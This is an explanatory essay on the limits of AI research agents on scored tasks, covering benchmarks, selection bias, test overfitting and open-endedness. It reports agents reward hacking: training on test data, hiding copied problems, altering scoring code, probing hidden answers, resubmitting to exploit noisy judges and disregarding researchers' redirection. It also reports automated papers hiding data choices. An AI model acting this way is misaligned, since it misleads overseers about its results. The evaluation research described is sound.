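# The limits of automated research on structured tasks: originality, open-endedness and the transfer of agent-discovered methods

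## What is automated research, and what makes a task structured?

Automated research is research in which an AI system proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human help. Machine learning suits it because experiments need only code and computing time. Much of the interest comes from forecasting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that many predictions of very fast AI progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Most of the evidence on agents' research ability comes from tasks that a program can score, and agents now do well on many of these. They have done much less well when they also had to decide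 what to ask and what would count as an answer.

### The agent and its loop

A research agent is a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, together with tools, computing power and a loop in which to run experiments. The software around the model is its scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scaffold. It shows the model the task and the record of everything so far, and the model replies with a request, such as running a command or searching the web. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the record and shows the model the updated version. It also manages permissions and condenses the record when it grows too long. The choice of scaffold can change results substantially. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% on the paper's benchmark in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, though the lower figure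 comes from a single run.

Within this cycle, the agent usually does its research by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. One of the simplest examples is Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It has three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody changes it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains a small language model and its training code, and the agent may edit any of it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

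In each turn of the loop, the agent reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes a change, such as halving the amount of text the model processes before each update so that more updates fit into the same time. It then rewrites the code and trains the model for five minutes. The scoring code measures how well the trained model predicts text it did not see in training. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it restores the previous version. Either way, it records the result and starts again. A chart of Karpathy's, reproduced on the website Garry's List, shows 83 experiments and 15 improvements that the agent kept. One was halving the batch of text, and most of the others were similar adjustments, such as a higher learning rate (the size of each update) for one part of the model.

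Longer runs are messier. Rank and colleagues print a condensed record of one in which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, better at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Much of the work was ordinary engineering under a deadline. The agent first tested the original model, which solved none of 20 problems. It found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the training run hit a time limit at 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file and reached 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 104 turns and 9 hours and 20 minutes, and cost $4.62 in model fees.

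The steps also don't have to come in a set order. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project of April 2026, first gave their agents a fixed workflow that ran from idea through plan and code to full training. The agents did better without it. Under the workflow, they started compute-heavy training before checking the assumption behind an idea, whereas without it they tended to run a small test first. This observation comes from development logs, not a controlled comparison.

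### What people fix before the agent starts

In a structured task, people set the problem, metric, baseline, allowed changes, verifier and budget before the agent begins. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, has all six. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes 153 agent runs on one version of the contest. The problem is to train a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) until its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting unseen text, falls to 3.28. The metric is the number of training steps, and fewer is better. The baseline is a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps. Agents may change the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates), its schedules, the parameters' starting values and some other settings. To claim a record, an agent trains its recipe eight times.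 The verifier, a program the agent cannot edit, accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859, which leaves about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. The budget is up to about eight days on a machine with eight H200 chips.

The baseline is the result that a new method has to beat. If it is set carelessly, new methods look better than they are. Suppose an untuned recipe needs 4,000 steps, but an afternoon of adjusting its settings would reduce that to 3,400. A new method that needs 3,500 steps would look like an improvement, even though it is worse than the old recipe with tuned settings.

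A random seed is the number that determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the parameters' starting values. Identical recipes with different seeds end with slightly different losses, so an agent that tries twenty seeds and reports the best can show a lower loss without having improved the recipe. Prime Intellect fixed the eight seeds because models in earlier experiments had taken advantage of being able to choose how many runs to count.

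A held-out test is data, or a whole benchmark, that the agent cannot use during its search and that serves only to check the result. The more often the agent is scored on the test, the less independent that check becomes. Wen and colleagues hid the test answers from their agents but let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and concluded that the test had in effect become part of the search.

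A proxy metric stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. The number of steps to reach a loss of 3.28 is a proxy for how well a method trains language models in general. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods that win the contest would be useful in real training.

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It is one reason a high score may not reflect a good method. In experiments by Rank and colleagues, some agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it in place of their own. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, agents worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

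### Degrees of structure

Tasks differ in how much of this people decide in advance. The table gives four examples, with the most structured on the left. It leaves out the budget because any of the four can have one.

| | Kaggle-style competition | Speeding up the training of a small model | Finding a better way to train from weak labels | Explaining how personas arise in language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
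| Problem | Predict a given quantity from given data | Reach a set loss in fewer steps | Make up for errors in the labels | A topic only |
| Baseline | Other entrants' scores | A tuned recipe | Earlier methods, tuned by hand | None |
| Allowed changes | Any predictor | The optimizer and some settings | Almost any training method | Anything |
| Metric | The contest's formula | Number of steps | Share of a performance gap recovered | The researcher's choice |
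| Verifier | A script with hidden answers | A script and eight fixed seeds | A remote scoring program | Expert judgement |

Kaggle is a website that hosts prediction contests. The organiser supplies the data, hides part of the answers and ranks the entries by a published formula, so an entrant only has to find a better predictor. The speedrun is almost as tightly specified, but it requires more experimental judgement because the differences between recipes are small compared with the noise. Prime Intellect gave its agents a rulebook with an estimate of that noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs cluster near the top of the results.

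Training from weak labels begins as a real research question. A strong model has to learn from examples that a weaker model has labelled, some of them wrongly. How close can it come to the performance it would have reached with correct labels? Wen and colleagues turned the question into a structured task by giving it a score, the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

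Each term is a model's performance on test data. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, and a new method 75%, the score is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat preferences, where the task is to predict which of two answers people preferred. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Nobody told the agents what a solution should look like, although each started from a different, loosely worded direction. The score is also a more distant proxy than a count of training steps, because in Anthropic's account of the project, the weak model stands for humans and the strong one for future AI systems much more capable than the people overseeing them.

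Research on personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show, has no such score to improve. A researcher trying to explain how personas arise has to decide what a persona is, which models to study and what observation would rule an explanation out. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a narrower question, whether personas can be decomposed, measured and controlled as positions in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights. They listed the kinds of evidence they wanted, including at least one test on a behaviour that the agent had not trained for directly, and gave the agent six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agent still had to choose the traits, measurements and comparisons, and to judge when the evidence was good enough. Researchers who had spent months on the same question graded the result.

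### Structured benchmarks and current results

The best-known early benchmarks, *RE-Bench* and MLE-Bench, are now dated. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) set seven engineering problems in machine learning, each with a starting solution, a machine and a way to score progress, and compared agents with 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. MLE-Bench (OpenAI, October 2024) consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. Clark reports that its top score rose from 16.9% at launch to 64.4% in February 2026.

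The more recent PostTrainBench (March 2026) concerns post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small base model, a target test, one H100 chip and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The best agent at launch averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own makers. On function calling, which means issuing correctly formatted commands to other software, one agent brought a Google model to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues caution that Google was building a general-purpose assistant, while the agent was optimising for a single test. Agents have since improved on the early scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that do so by organising the agent's work better, including one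 that keeps a tree of the data sets it has tried.

The speedrun shows how strong agents had become by the summer of 2026. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that two agents had made about 10,000 training runs and that the better one needed 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990. By August the human record stood at 2,600. Working from the 3,290-step baseline without internet access, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to that record. Opus 5 came next with 53.6%. These are each model's best results from several runs, and Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days while Opus 5's lasted 2.9. After the first 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, less than the 54 or so that typically separate two runs of the same model. Agents also improved steeply on an Anthropic task of speeding up the training of a small model on an ordinary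 processor. Clark reports average speedups there of 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

It is harder to say how much human work such results replace. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers it difficult to compare the size of agents' contributions to optimization problems with human effort, and warns that successes are more likely to be reported than failures. Prime Intellect published the records of its runs, which helps with selective reporting but does not make the comparison with human effort easier.

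These tasks also cover only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" (2026) divides the work of researchers at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and argues that forecasts rely on the ones that are easy to measure. Adjusting a small model, for example, is very different from coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing cannot lead an agent to choose hypotheses, or to recognize that an approach has failed and it should start over. If they are right, a rising score could reflect faster search within a problem that people have already framed, and have little to do with framing the problem. What can we infer about an agent's capacity for discovery from its success on a structured task? And do the methods that agents find this way still work on other data, with other models and at larger scales?

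## When does a high score mislead about the method behind it?

A method can score well on a structured task without being better than the baseline. Its score may be the luckiest of many, or the agent may have overfitted by tailoring the method to the quirks of a test it used repeatedly. The agent may also have raised the score by reward hacking. Human researchers face the same problems, but an agent can run hundreds of experiments in a few days, so there are many more chances for a lucky score or overfitting.

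### The best of many noisy scores

Every score depends partly on luck. If a model answers about half the questions correctly on a 2,500-question test, random variation in the choice of questions gives its score a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Retraining the model with a different random seed adds more noise.

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are no better than the baseline, and the noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of one point. Each method has about a 2% chance of appearing more than two points better than the baseline, but the chance that at least one does is about 97%. On average, the best will appear about 2.6 points better, although its true gain is zero. This is selection bias, which arises because choosing a result for being high also means choosing favourable noise. The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.5 points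 for 10 methods to 3.2 for 1,000.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Variants of a single method usually get many of the same questions right, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Still, many attempts can make a strict pass mark much easier to pass by chance. Under the nanoGPT speedrun's rule, a recipe that only just misses the standard has about a one in a thousand chance of passing. If an agent submitted 150 such recipes with independent errors, the chance that at least one would pass is about 14%.

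In practice, some methods really are better than others, and the task is to estimate how much of an observed gain is real. If true gains and noise both follow bell curves, and the average true gain is zero, the best estimate is:

estimated true gain = observed gain × (true variance / total variance)

A method's true gain can be estimated by multiplying its observed gain by the ratio of true variance to total variance. The true variance measures how much the methods really differ, and the total also includes the variance of the noise. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of half a point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. Squaring these gives variances of 0.25 and 1, so the ratio is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The best of 150 methods will appear about 3 points better than the baseline, but its estimated true gain is only 0.6 points. If the true gains had a standard deviation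 of two points, the ratio would be 0.8 and an observed gain of 3 points would shrink only to 2.4.

A researcher can estimate the noise by scoring the same method several times, with new seeds and new questions, and then subtract its variance from the variance of all the scores. But shrinking scores on this basis underestimates a rare breakthrough. If 149 methods do nothing and one truly gains five points, the estimate for that method falls to about 0.7 points.

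Retesting the winner avoids this problem. The agent chose the winner partly because of its luck in the first test, but luck in a new test is independent of that choice and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the new score equals the true gain on average. The best of the 150 useless methods would fall from 2.6 points to around zero. One new score still has a point of noise, which averaging four independent evaluations would halve. If the luck came from the questions, the retest needs new questions, not just new seeds. The researcher must also retest only the winner or report every retest, because reporting only the best of ten retested finalists would reintroduce the bias.

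### Consulting the same test repeatedly

Researchers usually distinguish a validation set, which they use to choose among methods, from a test set, which they use once at the end. The two differ only in how researchers use them. An agent that can submit to a test without limit, as Wen and colleagues' agents could, turns the test set into a validation set, even if it never sees the questions. The agent learns a little from each score about which changes happen to suit those questions, and uses that to choose its next change.

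The possible damage depends on how much the agent learns from the feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard result to put a limit on it. Suppose the feedback could have led the agent to any of N different models, and the test has n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's test score and its true performance on data of the same kind is no larger than:

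√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With a test of 5,000 examples and a probability of 95%, the limit on the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy is 1.9 percentage points for one model chosen in advance (N = 1). If an agent sees the exact accuracy of each of 50 submissions, it could respond in so many ways that the limit rises to about 21 points. If it learns only whether each submission beat the previous best, and stops after seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues put the limit at 4.7 points. These are worst cases, and real gaps are usually much smaller.

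*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between validation and test scores on 22 of MLE-Bench's Kaggle competitions. Over 24 hours, the validation scores of an agent called AIDE kept improving while its results on the hidden test levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers calculated that the share of attempts that won a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points if agents had picked their final entries by test score instead of validation score. That somewhat overstates what better selection could achieve, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

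Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, but noise could produce the same pattern. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish the two in *AIRA2*. In the earlier set-up, agents divided the data, wrote the scoring code and reported the scores themselves, so a lucky division could make a poor method look good. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, which left the search with nothing to improve. For their new agent, AIRA2, the researchers divided the data once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final entry. A separate program did the scoring, and the agent saw scores from the search data but never the answers.

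Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 competitions and measured its percentile rank, roughly the share of entrants it would have beaten. Its average rank rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72 hours, while a version without the new protocol did not improve further. They attribute 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours to the protocol.

Test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final entry was chosen by its score on the search data. Overfitting to that data should have made them worse. Choosing on the unseen 10% instead made little difference. The researchers conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline. The results are good evidence against serious overfitting in searches of this length, although the researchers warn that it could become a problem with more computing power. It is harder to tell which part of the protocol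 helped most, because fixed data, hidden answers and outside scoring were introduced together. The experiment also does not rule out that the underlying model learned some winning Kaggle solutions in training, since many are public.

### Hidden choices in automated papers

Some systems automate a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper, so they also choose the data sets, the metrics and which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah ran four controlled experiments on two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that neither system would have seen it before.

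The first experiment tested how the systems chose benchmarks. They had to pick four of 20 data sets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. The researchers also supplied a best earlier score for each, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see these scores, and 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data sets. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whose order changed from run to run.

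To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test answers. Neither system did, but in seven of 40 runs they used only part of the data or made up their own, and four of these runs reported accuracies above 97%. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

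In the experiment on metrics, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 could report two equally suitable measures of accuracy, one weighted towards sequences with many shapes and the other towards sequences with many colours. The researchers corrupted some labels to worsen the scores on one measure. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the measure with the better score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. It reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs when that was listed first, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the colour measure was first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures.

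The bias was clearest when the systems chose which result to report. The researchers took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed the order of the test scores without changing anything else. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the system chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49.0% of trials, up from zero. Preferring a strong test score can be reasonable, but the system's paper then presents that score as an independent check, so the luck that helped the experiment get chosen also inflates the reported result.

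Such problems are hard to detect from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for each flaw in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, and both systems date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. But any system that selects results by their test scores will have the same bias, however good its model.

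### Pursuing the measurement instead of the goal

Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the code and data from agents' runs on PostTrainBench. In one group of agents, the model raised 23 flags for the use of test material in training. Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest overall score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Some agents trained directly on test questions, while others wrote training examples that closely matched the questions their model had failed. One agent changed the names in copied problems, apparently to hide where they came from.

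Rank and colleagues' results only weakly support their view that capability is linked to rule-breaking because stronger agents seem better at finding shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second, with 21.6% to Opus 4.6's 23.2%, and had no flagged runs. The benchmark gave every flagged run the untrained model's score, so the cheating that the auditor caught did not put Opus 4.6 in first place.

Some violations look unintentional. A public copy of the function-calling test is labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise that it contained the test questions. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI model. About four and a half hours and several failed attempts later, it did so anyway, probably because the rule had dropped out of its condensed record. Agents also sometimes kept to the rules. One considered using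 a finished version of the model, but reread its instructions and went back to the permitted one.

After an agent altered the scoring code in early trials of PostTrainBench, the benchmark's designers made the instructions stricter and added the automated auditor. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study using machine-learning tasks with planted optional shortcuts, notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules look like fixes added for similar reasons.

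Agents can still take shortcuts when the scoring is hidden. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 recent research problems, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. After checking the code by hand, they accepted only six of those results as valid. In the other five, the agent had found test answers or test data online, or had started from a public model that had probably already been trained on the test or a very similar task. One of the five had a perfect score, compared with a published best of 78%.

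Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, looked more closely at what agents were trying to do. It had teams of four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours, and questioned them about their work mid-run using copies of their conversations. In one run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without making it incoherent. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. But the logs showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had begun optimising directly against the held-out score. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit selection bias.

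In one run, agents had to write an essay arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and a language model judged it. After about 150 submissions the text had barely changed, because the agents had concluded that the judge was noisy and kept resubmitting the same essay in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers told them to return to real research, but they mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. When the run was repeated without intervention, agents again resorted to resubmitting. One started gathering new data after a restart had cleared its record, but it went back to pursuing a higher score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

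The metric failed in the most successful run, where the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then built harder tests and used them to find a more durable method. A second run went much the same way. Arcadia Impact interprets this to mean that agents who could no longer raise their score were free to pursue the purpose of the task. They may also have been helped by having a clear purpose and being able to build harder tests easily, neither of which was true of the essay. Agents' accounts of their own aims can be unreliable, so the record of what they submitted is stronger evidence.

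### How much good test design can remove

Better benchmark design can prevent many misleading scores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in past benchmarks and argues that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start. Denying the agent access to the answers and the scoring code prevents the crudest hacks. A final test that the agent can use only once removes most of the effect of luck and overfitting.

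Repeated testing also seems to do less harm in practice than the worst-case limits allow. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Opus agents develop models on eight data sets, for up to several hundred rounds each, guided only by a validation score. On all eight data sets, performance on held-out data closely followed the validation score. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did just as well.

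The researchers' explanation is that successful methods usually consist of a few familiar choices, such as the type of network and the size of each batch of data. A method that can be described briefly can contain little that is tailored to the quirks of one test. To check this, they had a model summarise each improvement in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

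They then tried to make the explanation fail by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. New agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce any of these 38 inflated results. The new agents also failed to reproduce six of the other 64 results, so the check raises some false alarms. It is still a practical way to tell whether a gain comes from the method or from fitting the validation examples.

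The held-out data in these experiments came from the same source as the validation data, so the results do not show how the methods would perform on other data or with larger models. But a gain that holds up under a fresh test, hidden scoring and a review of the code is still evidence that the method works with the data, model and scale on which the agent found it. The six results that Hambardzumyan and colleagues cleared come closest to this standard. In four of them, which concern molecular properties, AIRA2 trained its models from scratch and improved on the best published results by 8% to 29%.

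## What does open-ended research demand beyond a structured task?

Even when a method found on a structured task passes a fresh test and a code review, it answers a question that people chose for the agent. Before the agent started, they also decided what would count as an answer, which measurements to trust and, through the budget, roughly when to give up. An agent in the nanoGPT speedrun can drop an idea that isn't working, but it never has to ask whether the number of training steps is the wrong thing to study. In open-ended research, the investigator makes all of these decisions and often has to change them midway.

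### The decisions behind one discovery

Grokking is a neural network's sudden success on new examples long after it has memorised its training data. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) describes how two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, came across it. They wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. At first, the models memorised the sums and failed on new ones. Then the researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found that the models had learned to add.

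In the main example in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small network learns to divide modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. It trains on half of the possible equations and gets nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it makes almost no progress until 100,000 steps and becomes nearly perfect only at about a million. The usual measurements don't predict this improvement. The loss on the unseen equations rises from step 100 to about step 100,000. Engineers typically stop training when that loss starts to rise, so following their usual practice would have ended the run long before the discovery.

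The team broke the rule by accident when a member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). The researchers used their judgement afterwards, when they dropped their original question about the number of examples and asked why a network that seemed to have failed could suddenly succeed. A leaderboard for arithmetic would have recorded a perfect score without identifying the delay as the interesting part. A short time limit, such as Autoresearch's five minutes per experiment, could have prevented the discovery.

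Power and colleagues also had to decide what would count as an answer to the new question. They repeated the experiment with other operations and random seeds, and varied the amount of data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, each further 1% cut in the data lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. These experiments established a pattern, but an explanation came only later, when other researchers examined the internal workings of trained networks and found two competing mechanisms, one that memorises and one that computes the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this explanation predicted two further effects, which experiments confirmed.

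The later work also produced better measurements. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) tracks the computing mechanism inside one network and finds that it forms between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the ordinary test loss stays flat and falls only afterwards. But researchers usually derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to its earlier stages, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to continue the first run. Grokking is a single, unusually lucky case, but it shows that all four decisions can be open at once and that the standard choice can be wrong for several of them.

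### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, examined the same difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He thought a formal definition impossible, and instead called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
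- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- The solver can also represent the permitted moves, and any others it might consider.
- The same representation has room for any knowledge the solver could acquire about the problem.
- If the problem involves the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of actions accurately.
- All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

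The speedrun clearly meets the testing condition, because a program accepts or rejects each record. It doesn't fully meet the knowledge condition, because an agent may bring in an idea from another field that nobody listed in advance. Simon noticed the same thing about theorem proving, where a solver may borrow an analogy or switch to a different representation of the problem. Structure is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on the solver's abilities. In chess, choosing a single move can be a well-structured problem, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

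Simon went further and argued that hardly any problems start out well structured. In his view, people make them so by preparing ill-structured problems for a solver, and much of the effort of problem solving goes into this preparation. But he saw no reason to think this preparation required a kind of thinking that machines lacked. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed four decades of later research and largely agreed, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

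### When an objective leads away from the goal

Whoever prepares a problem usually chooses a score, assuming that raising it brings the solver closer to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested that assumption on simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm bred the small neural networks that steered the robots by repeatedly selecting the higher-scoring networks and altering them at random. In one version, a network's score depended on how close to the exit its robot finished. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot stuck in one outscored a robot that had set off on the longer route out. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive.

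Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the place where the robot finished, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots finished, including some from earlier generations. The score ρ is the average distance to them, so it is high where few robots have finished. The program checked for the exit only to know when to stop.

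| | Novelty search | Distance to exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs that succeeded | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing in new places, did better, but its advantage disappeared without the walls because robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space. Lehman and Stanley had removed the objective but kept a good deal of human structure, including their own choice of what counted as new. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that very different finishing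 places looked alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, found a similar effect with pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people bred images by repeatedly selecting ones they liked. One line produced a skull after 74 generations, from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley then used pictures from the site as targets and ran the same algorithm, automatically scoring images by their resemblance to the target. It failed to recreate the more complex images, and reached the simpler ones only with needlessly large networks. Since people had guided the original search, the result supports guiding a search by human interest rather than by resemblance to a target, but it doesn't support removing guidance altogether.

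Neither experiment used language models, which can use more information than a score. Wen and colleagues point out that an agent can read the training logs, see that an idea failed because of a bad setting, and rescue it, whereas an evolutionary algorithm would probably drop it. This makes agents less likely to be trapped by a deceptive score, but it doesn't help much if the logs also show no sign of progress, as with grokking.

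### A formal definition of open-endedness

Novelty by itself is easy to produce, since random noise keeps changing. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore add a second requirement. They consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as designs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if:

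for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. It is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some later artifact is harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the series of artifacts always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

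Suppose someone reads a research group's papers in order and tries to predict the later ones. After ten papers, the reader's expected error is 3 for the twentieth paper and 5 for the fortieth. The work is novel because papers further ahead are harder to predict. After fifteen papers, the expected error for the twentieth has fallen to 2, so the work is also learnable, since reading more of it improves the predictions. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the viewer has learned what noise is like, and one that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't learnable because earlier channels give no clue to the next.

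Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long the observer watches. They estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a huge family of simulated 3D tasks, stays open-ended for about a month of training before the novelty levels off. The definition does not separately require the artifacts a system produces to be true or important, and whatever the observer chooses to predict counts as interesting.

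Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts but that they could learn from. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so even a highly structured task can produce an open-ended series of results. But open-ended research also includes choosing the task, which AlphaGo never did.

### Does success on structured tasks carry over?

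The argument that it need not has three premises:

1. In a structured task, people choose the question, the test of an answer and the main measurements.
2. In open-ended research, the investigator has to make those choices.
3. An agent can search well once the choices are made and still make them badly.

If all three are true, a high score on structured tasks does not show that an agent would succeed at open-ended research.

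The claims about who makes the choices are true more or less by definition, although Simon's point about degrees applies, since a speedrun agent that measures the noise for itself has made a small choice about measurement. The disagreement is over whether searching and choosing can be separated in practice. They were in the maze, where the same algorithm went from three successes to 39 when people changed what it rewarded. There is some direct evidence for language-model agents too. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents abandoned promising directions on poor evidence and never fundamentally changed course.

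The conclusion still allows for the two abilities usually improving together. A model that gets better at working out why a training run failed may also get better at noticing that a question is badly posed. Scores on structured tasks would then be a useful but imperfect guide to research ability.

### The pull of measurable problems

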